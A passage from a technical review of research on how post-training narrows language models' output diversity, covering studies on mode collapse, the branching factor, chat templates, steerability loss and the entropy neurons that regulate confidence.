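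This describes the best possible solution, which real training usually stops before reaching. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how models change during training. They trained models on everyday dilemmas where cultural values lead to different reasonable choices, always rewarding the same side, such as individualism over collectivism. In preference training, that side became more dominant as training went on, and when the KL penalty was weaker, as the formula predicts.

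Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect without any reward or penalty. It raises the probability of the example answers, and when each question has only one example answer, it trains the model to give that answer all the probability. Dierking and colleagues found that after training on a small part of the data, fine-tuned models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Their data was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary fine-tuning should have a weaker effect.

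### Where in training the loss occurs

In April 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage of a real training process. They used 13 published versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from one base model by three routes:

- The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
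- The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but with example answers from a wider range of sources and without the written-out reasoning.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. The researchers measured how much the answers varied in wording and meaning, whether they agreed logically, and the effective number of dissimilar answers. To measure variety in meaning, they turned each answer into a vector and calculated the average distance between pairs. The table shows how this measure changed at each stage, as a percentage of its value in the base model.

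| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same sequence of training methods but lose variety at different stages, so the methods alone can't explain the losses. The training data seems to matter a great deal. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used broader data, which raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of sources, but the two datasets also differ in format and subject, and the study didn't vary the number of sources by itself. DPO then removed much of the regained variety, and both models ended at about the same level.

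RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety (93%), but its models had also changed little in other ways. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, they got 50% to 61% of answers right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their stories were about as good as the base model's. The reinforcement learning in this study had no KL penalty, so in theory enough of it would move all the probability to the answers with the highest reward. The variety that RL-Zero kept may therefore depend more on how far the training went than on the method.

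Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could itself make the answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by supplying an empty reasoning section, so the model answered at once. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, by up to 32%, but variety didn't recover, except slightly on stories and on a test of following formatting instructions. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, not in the answer format.

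### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts measured how this narrowing affects behaviour by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from stages of the open Tulu recipe: after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the full process.

The post-trained models prefer 7 when asked for a single random number. When asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10 in a row, they used the numbers more evenly but usually didn't repeat any. Truly random lists of this kind most often contain three repeats, as did the base model's. A list can therefore look evenly spread and still be easy to predict, because a number that has already appeared is unlikely to appear again.

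In rock-paper-scissors and a simple hide-and-seek game, predictability has a cost. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and played the best reply to its most likely move. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses (percentage points) | Hide-and-seek: rounds not found |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | about 85% |
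| Base | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tulu, full process | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each made the model easier to beat, and the last stage of the Tulu recipe had little further effect. Post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but base models didn't show this pattern consistently.

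West and Potts held small poetry contests on four everyday subjects, with five four-line poems from each of three models. In 720 paired comparisons, people judged the poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest but never the most pleasant one. Its winning poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", whereas one of the post-trained models opened with "Rich aroma fills the air". Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If the raters who supply training data have similar tastes, preference training would favour pleasant poems over original ones. Four contests are too few to settle this, and judging each model by its best poem favours models with uneven output.

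### How alike are the answers of different models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same narrowing in ordinary use. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. In the main results, which cover 25 models, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models wrote an identical nine-word motto. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

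The study doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because it doesn't compare models before and after it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may resemble one another because they share training data or because some learned from others' output, but they don't determine the cause.

A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compare it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a subject, a vocabulary and a format. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues'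 pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might also give that answer often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, where metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. A later version of the paper makes the weaker claim that these are two regions of a two-dimensional plot. In 750 new answers from 15 recent models, the river appeared in 80.5% and the weaver in 13.6%, with dozens of other images in the rest or alongside them. In the paper's original data, the river appeared in 90.2%. The two-group description was wrong, but these models do repeatedly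 favor one image.

### Fewer words or fewer ideas?

Low token entropy and a shortage of ideas are different things. If every text expresses exactly one idea, the entropy of a model's answers splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(idea) + H(wording, given the idea)

A model that always compares time to a river, but in 1,000 equally likely wordings, has a text entropy of 6.9 nats and an idea entropy of zero. If it instead chooses among ten equally likely metaphors, each with a fixed wording, its text entropy is 2.3 nats, all from the choice of idea. Average entropy per token can also obscure variety in ideas, because a single word may determine the idea. In a 100-token answer, the choice among ten equally likely metaphors adds only 0.023 nats per token to the average.

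In the Olmo 3 study, the final Think model's responses to story prompts were more varied in wording but more similar in meaning than the base model's. The score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording variety may come from the base model repeating itself, which would lower its starting score.

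The pattern is reversed for computer code. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that preference training, especially reinforcement learning, made programs more alike in wording and structure but no less varied in what they computed.

Measures based on vectors don't settle the matter either, because they are affected by style as well as ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling images. The effective number of dimensions over which the answers spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that was not statistically significant. The idea count is uncertain because the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to any idea roughly doubled, and some of those answers may have contained new ideas.

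### How much of the lost variety was worth having?

A base model's answers vary partly because many are wrong or incoherent, and post-training is meant to remove those. Some disagreement among raters is also noise. In the worked example, if the 40% who chose B had made mistakes, a model that answers A 98% of the time would be an improvement. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that other researchers attribute much of this to chance.

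Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety had been among wrong answers. On six tasks whose answers a program can check, they measured variety among all answers and among only the correct ones. On the test of formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another. This method doesn't work for stories, which have no correct answer. A judging model chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the effective number of different stories had fallen by 63%.

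Shypula and colleagues combined quality and variety in one measure, which they call effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of different valid answers divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a base model makes 100 attempts at a program and 10 of them work, each behaving differently. A post-trained model also makes 100 attempts and 90 work, but they show only 30 different behaviours. The post-trained model scores 0.30 and the base model scores 0.10, even though the base model's valid answers are more varied.

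The researchers compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. Measures that ignored quality often showed less variety after preference training. But on effective diversity, which accounts for quality, preference-trained models scored higher than both base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning. Their working programs were less varied, but they scored higher because far more of their programs worked.

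The measure's scores depend heavily on how it weighs quality. For stories, it multiplies the difference between two stories by both of their quality scores, so two stories that each score 0.9 count over three times as much as two equally different stories that each score 0.5. For programs, one version of the measure compares pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that kept attempting the same program and got it to run half the time would score about 0.5, while one that always got it to run would score zero. This rule may explain some of the post-trained models' advantage on that version.

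Which model is more useful also depends on how many answers someone wants. *The Choice of Divergence*, another ICLR 2026 paper, describes how reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers often makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. In the Olmo 3 study, taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised accuracy by 24% for the base model and by 0.4% for Think, whose 16 answers were nearly all the same. Think was still much more accurate, because its single answers were already right 93% of the time.

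## Whether the wider range of answers is lost or only unused

When an instruction-tuned model gives 17 as its random number nearly every time, post-training may have built a narrow way of answering that the base model didn't have, or selected one of many that it already had. Building one could require new components or connections, whereas selecting one could take little more than a change in which existing components are active.

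Post-training could select a narrow mode that already existed in the base model and still destroy the model's ability to give other answers. Researchers have therefore tried both to make base models' answers as narrow as those of assistants and to make assistants' answers as varied as those of base models.

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the early form of the selection account, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that post-training mostly teaches a model which of its existing formats to use when it talks to people. The assistant's knowledge and skills would then come from the base model, and post-training would mainly change its style.

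### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues took up this hypothesis in 2025 and extended their work in later versions of the paper. Their branching factor, the exponential of a model's average entropy per token (the entropy rate), treats all the possible answers to a prompt as a tree. If H is the total entropy of those answers, their effective number is exp(H). A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has Bᴺ endpoints, so setting the two numbers equal gives

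B = exp(H / N)

Small differences in the branching factor B compound quickly. There are effectively about a million different 20-token texts when B is 2, but only about 38 when B is 1.2.

The researchers estimated the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, using 50 answers to each prompt. The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5. The drop was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected it more than the model's size, the model's generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

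The branching factor tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's text so far with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. Both kinds of model therefore seem to become more predictable as they build on their own output. Post-training lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

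### Why sampler settings matter less after post-training

A low branching factor leaves the sampler with few alternatives. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. If the more likely one has a probability of 98% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises it to 99.8%, which will rarely change the text. If its probability is 60%, the same change raises it to 66%.

Yang and colleagues checked this on the science and technology questions of MMLU, using models that reasoned in writing before answering. The table compares accuracy at a less random setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) with accuracy at temperature 1 and no truncation.

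| Model | Cautious setting | Temperature 1, no truncation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

At each size, the post-trained model lost less than its base version. The paper reports that post-trained models typically lost under 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost nearly 20%, slightly more than the much larger base model. Branching therefore can't be the whole explanation. A stronger model may also recover better after the sampler draws an unlikely token.

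Even so, these results weaken the sampler view for assistants.

### Opening words that narrow a base model

If an assistant's narrow mode already exists in the base model, the right opening should be enough to make the base model answer in that mode. Yang and colleagues tested this with a method called nudging. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but wherever it gave its top token a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these nudges came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped. They conclude that post-training steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which lead to continuations that were already predictable under the base model.

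The random-token experiment makes this more convincing, because it shows that inserted text doesn't always narrow what follows. But nudging replaces the base model's choice where the model is most uncertain, which could lower the measured branching factor even if the rest of the answer were no more predictable. The experiment also doesn't compare what the base and post-trained models predict after the same opening. If their predictions still differed, post-training would have changed more than the choice of opening words.

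Nudging changes the text but not the weights, so the base model can write narrowly without new machinery. As with steering vectors, this doesn't settle whether the machinery is separate or shared. Yang and colleagues measured only output probabilities and say they have no explanation of the mechanism.

### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can also widen the range of answers a post-trained model produces. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for five answers to a request in one reply, each with its probability. In one version, they asked for answers from the tails of the distribution, with probabilities below 0.10.

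Their explanation begins with the people who rate answers for preference training. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour typical answers even when others are equally good. The researchers write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. They then checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

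Substituting this reward into the formula for the best solution to preference training gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two equally good jokes have base probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the more typical joke's share rises to about 94%. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, but a preference for typical text would explain why equally good answers earn unequal rewards. The example shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because HelpSteer's ratings have their own scale and the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

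Zhang and colleagues argue that different prompts collapse to different modes. If a user asks for one joke, the most probable reply is a stereotypical joke, but if the user asks for a distribution of jokes, it is a list that resembles the distribution the model learned before post-training. In their example, models asked to name a US state kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote out a distribution over states, that distribution was close to the frequencies of the state names in a large public training corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

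In poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, and larger models gained more than small ones. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The remaining third may be lost, or a better prompt might recover it.

Asking for probabilities may not be the part of verbalized sampling that helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers to a simple question. After up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 93.8%. Zhang and colleagues had found that verbalized sampling beat ordinary lists on creative tasks, so the benefit may depend on the task.

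A model can give varied answers in a list even if it has no hidden distribution to draw on. By the time it writes its second joke, the first is part of the text it is continuing, and lists in the training data rarely repeat an item. The post-trained models in West and Potts's study likewise avoided repeats when they listed random numbers. Varied lists prove that the model can still produce the other answers, but not that the base model's distribution survives intact or that the model uses the same components for a listed joke as for a single one.

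### The effect of the chat template

Most assistants receive a user's request inside a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark who is speaking and where each turn begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces the variety of answers. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without it, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The nine tasks included explanations, story completion and book recommendations.

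Variety was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average distance in meaning between completions of the same short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 when the template was removed. Requests for random news produced headlines on sport, health and politics without the template, but overwhelmingly on science with it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so at least some of the variety survives post-training and the template suppresses it.

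The researchers then removed the template in steps to see which part mattered. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain user and assistant labels, with no special tokens, allowed more variety than the full template but much less than the bare request. So the dialogue format itself seems to cue less varied answers. The template also lowered next-token entropy from early in the answer and weakened the effect of raising the temperature.

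Telling the model to be creative while keeping the template usually didn't restore the lost variety. On one set of story prompts, the instruction raised a small Llama model's variety score from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48. For travel recommendations, however, the instruction increased variety more than removing the template did.

Some of the extra variety came with worse answers. A reward model scored answers written with the template higher than those written without it. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned, dropping the template also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 24%, possibly just because the model had learned to answer in the template. When they fine-tuned a model on the same data without chat formatting, its answers were better than those of the model trained with the template. They report that it also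 kept about as much variety as a bare request allows, but on two of the three story datasets its variety score was closer to the templated model's.

The template seems to work as a switch, but Yun and colleagues didn't examine activations, so they can't say what it changes inside the network. Their setup would suit a study of activations, since the weights and the request stay the same and only the template changes. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the mode from the network's direct response to the template's extra tokens.

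### When an instruction no longer works

A model could also lose the ability to leave its default when asked, and Dierking and colleagues found evidence of this in October 2026. They call it default collapse when a model keeps taking one side on questions that don't ask for a particular view. In-context steerability is the ability to take the other side when the prompt asks for it. They measured the two separately because a model could have a strong default and still follow such an instruction.

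The models, from the GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 families, were highly steerable at first. As one-sided training continued, they became less able to answer from the opposing point of view, even when the prompt described that view and told them to follow it. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When a model failed to follow the instruction on a multiple-choice question, it gave the trained answer regardless of which view it was supposed to take.

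The researchers wanted to know whether the models couldn't tell which answer fitted the opposing view or could tell but didn't give it. They kept the question the same but asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view. The models lost this ability, which the paper calls recognition, at about the same rate as they lost steerability. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed at recognition.

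However, these scores may exaggerate the loss. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched each view to the right answer. A model that always picked the trained answer would be right for only one view, so it would score zero even if its activations still distinguished the two views. Training had rewarded this habit in the same multiple-choice format. Steerability also declined later when models answered in their own words than when they chose between options, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it.

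Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama models on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The relevant machinery had probably survived in some form that the prompt could no longer activate. But the speed of the recovery doesn't prove this, because the original fine-tuning had also taken effect within a small fraction of its first pass through the data. The researchers add that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the improvement may be partly transfer between the two tasks.

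"Lost" can therefore mean that a model no longer responds to an instruction, or that no trace of the ability remains in the weights. The study shows the first, though only under one-sided training. Showing the second would require looking inside the network.

### Does the base model determine where the assistant settles?

If later training selects among answers the base model already gave, an assistant's most common answers should resemble some of those earlier ones. Samanta, Holtzman and West tested this in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (June 2026) with 15 random choices, such as a digit, a die roll or a prime number under 50. They compared the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, with the versions from each later stage of training.

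For each choice, they started the reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. In the base models, the distribution of answers depended heavily on the opening, so one opening might favour 7 and another 1. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all the openings gave the same distribution, which closely matched one of the 100 from the base model.

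The researchers call this process crystallization, after the way a liquid solidifies around a seed crystal. The seed is the matching base distribution, and later training mostly moved probability onto the answers it already favoured. Those answers' share of the probability ended 1.43 times as high as in the base model for OLMo 2, and 1.28 times as high for Tulu 3. The share fell, though, when the task was to choose a number from 1 to 500.

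This fits the selection account, but it isn't quite a prediction, because Samanta and colleagues needed the fine-tuned model's answers to identify each seed. They looked for the base distribution closest to those answers, and one of the 100 candidates may come close to almost any plausible distribution over ten digits. They also report that a seed from one model family matches the other family's fine-tuned answers, but they found that seed in the same way. A stricter test would be to pick the seed before fine-tuning, which they list as future work.

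The evidence is weakest for open-ended requests. For colour names and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 openings gave a recognisable seed. The researchers instead used the average fine-tuned distribution and found that later training concentrated probability on that distribution's most common answers. This shows that the later stages strengthened preferences the model had after fine-tuning, but not that the base model already had them.

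The branching-factor results only partly support the view that supervised fine-tuning is the decisive stage. On a story-writing task, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3%, while DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

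Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more or less varied than a target, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can move them towards the target in either case. Apparent crystallization may therefore depend as much on the training examples as on the base model.

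A close match between the two distributions is also weak evidence that the same components produced them. The fine-tuned model could be using the circuit that the base model used after the seed opening, or it could have learned a different circuit that produces the same preferences. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could find the components that produce the base model's preference for 7 after the seed opening, then remove them from the fine-tuned model.

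### Training a model to have selectable modes

Developers can also create selectable modes deliberately. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes MoDA, a reinforcement-learning method that trains one set of weights to answer differently under different role numbers. The system prompt is just "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six, with no description of a personality. For each request, the model writes one answer per role.

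Each answer gets one reward for quality and another for being different. The second reward depends on how far the answer is in meaning from the most similar of the other five, so one odd answer can't raise the reward for the whole group. It applies only if the answer passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request. Without this threshold, a model could get the second reward for irrelevant or garbled text.

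When asked 100 times to "Name a shade of blue", the trained version of Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. On a set of open-ended requests, the average distance between its answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Using role numbers without training had a much smaller effect. With the same role prompts, the trained model's answers were 77% more varied than the original model's. The training therefore did more than bring out variety that the role prompts could already produce.

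The variety isn't always useful. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title, including *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. When the model could reason before answering, the average distance on the open-ended requests reached 0.91, a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Some of the model's answers may therefore have had little to do with the question, although the two studies' measures may not be directly comparable. On another creative benchmark, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in the same setting. The method also added little variety when the task was to propose a future scientific paper.

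The training also changed the model's standard behaviour, which leaving out the role number is supposed to restore. Without a role, average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% in the version that doesn't reason first.

MoDA shows that one set of weights can hold several modes and that a few words in the prompt can select among them. However, the six roles may not each have their own circuit. The paper reports no ablations of the network's components, so it doesn't show whether removing the components that matter for role 2 would leave role 5 intact.

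## What inside the network raises and lowers entropy

Post-training lowers entropy by changing the weights, so some components must produce sharper distributions than they did in the base model. The best-studied candidates are entropy neurons, a small group in the last MLP layer. They flatten or sharpen the distribution but rarely change which token is most likely. Researchers first noticed them in GPT-2, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) later explained how they work.

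### A temperature inside the network

Entropy neurons have long output vectors, but these vectors hardly favour any token over another. This is odd, because training usually penalises large weights, so the weights of a neuron with no effect should shrink. Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect to the rescaling step just before the unembedding. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the numbers in the residual stream and then divides by their standard deviation. Once the mean is zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length, so the logit of token i is

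zᵢ = k (wᵢ · x) / |x|

where x is the stream vector after subtracting the mean, |x| is its length, wᵢ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and k is a constant.

In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding shrinks about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions almost to nothing, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output therefore barely changes wᵢ · x for any token, but it makes x longer. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

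Suppose the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and an entropy neuron adds a vector that doubles the length of x. (If the added vector is at right angles to x, it has to be about 1.73 times as long as x.) The logits become 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, as if the sampler had applied a temperature of 2, and the entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.25 nats.

Unlike the sampler's temperature, this scaling can differ at every token. In principle, it could flatten the distribution after "The teacher opened the" and leave it sharp after "Addis".

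To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, both normally and with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor greatly reduced the change in loss for the six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The rescaling accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models, where the neurons must also act in some other way.

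In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant throughout GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model to adjust. The entropy neurons became inactive, as the explanation predicts. On a filtered test set, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm. GPT-2 can do almost as well without this mechanism, although other components may have taken over its function during fine-tuning.

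### Neurons that track how common a token is

Stolfo and colleagues also found a second type of neuron in the last layer, which they call token-frequency neurons. These change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

new zᵢ = zᵢ + c (ln fᵢ − average of ln f)

where fᵢ is the token's share of the training text and c depends on how active the neuron is. A positive c favours common tokens and a negative c favours rare ones. Because different tokens receive different amounts, these neurons can change the order of the tokens as well as the entropy.

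A model with no information about the next token does best by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data. In Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, the output was closer to these frequencies when its entropy was higher. A neuron that moves the output towards them therefore tends to make the model less certain.

One such neuron in Pythia brings the model's output closer to the true token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

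### What happens when a text repeats itself

To see these neurons in use, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated so that the model could predict the second half of the input by copying the first. Induction heads do this copying. They are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Entropy and loss both dropped sharply in the second half.

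The most influential entropy neuron reduced this drop. When the researchers capped its activation in the second half at its first-half average, entropy fell by up to another 70%. In ordinary web text that repeated a six-token sequence, the same cap lowered entropy by up to 20%.

The neuron seems to guard against overconfidence. It slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. On one web page, for example, GPT-2 wrongly predicted with high confidence that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

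The researchers then looked for what activates the neuron. When they disabled the main induction head by making it attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains little information about which token to copy, so the neuron probably responds to a general signal that the text is repeating, which other components seem to pass on.

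This is part of a circuit, because it connects attention heads to a neuron and the neuron to the entropy of the output. But repetition triggers it rather than genre, so the chorus of a song and a repeated clause in a contract should both activate it.

### Do entropy neurons favour memory over the prompt?

If entropy neurons restrain copying, they might also affect whether a model answers from memory or from its prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested this with prompts that state something false and then start to repeat it, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally continued with "English", but it continued with "Japanese" when its entropy neurons were fixed at their average activation.

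Such switches were rare. Across five models, the ablation changed the source of the answer (memory, prompt or neither) on 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. In three of the models, this rate was higher than the rates for at least 98% of random sets of neurons. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, it was higher than the rates for 91% and 92.5% of random sets, so the effect there could be due to chance.

The ablation had the clearest effect on prompts where the model had given neither the remembered answer nor the one in the prompt. In four of the five models, it changed 2.0% to 6.2% of these answers to the one in the prompt, compared with less than 1% when random neurons were ablated. The ablation had less effect on remembered answers. In Llama-3-8B, it changed only 0.5% of them to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.9% for random neurons.

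The test also can't isolate the temperature-like mechanism, because the models always chose the most likely token. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so a neuron that only rescaled them could not have changed any answer. The switches in answers must come from the neurons' small direct effects on individual logits. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but their results may be largely unrelated to how the neurons control entropy.

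### Does post-training change the entropy neurons?

An obvious explanation for assistants' low entropy is that post-training alters their entropy neurons. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the most uniform effect on the logits.

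Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. In each of five comparisons, eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons were the same before and after post-training. A measure that combines the size of a neuron's weights with the uniformity of its effect differed by less than 2% on average.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the study compared only weights. A neuron's effect also depends on how active it is, which earlier layers determine. If post-training made a neuron half as active during an assistant's replies, the neuron would lengthen the stream vector less and the distribution would be sharper, even though the neuron's own weights were the same. The study does show that post-training doesn't replace the entropy neurons with a new set. Testing whether the post-trained model uses them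 differently would require recording their activations in both models on the same text.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can keep entropy higher in a model's middle layers. Researchers can estimate the entropy at an intermediate layer by applying the unembedding there instead of at the end. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10 in the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. The pattern was similar in DeepSeek-Math-7B. Both models specialise in mathematics, and the estimates may be unreliable because the unembedding wasn't trained on intermediate layers.

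### A model's own replies and other people's text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, May 2026) showed that the low entropy of post-trained models depends heavily on context. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token (about 1.02 live tokens) when writing chat replies, and 1.74 nats (about 5.7 live tokens) when reading web pages with no chat template. The two entropy distributions hardly overlapped.

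The chat text in this comparison differs from the web pages in several ways at once. It has a template, it is in the assistant's turn, the model wrote it, and it covers different subjects.

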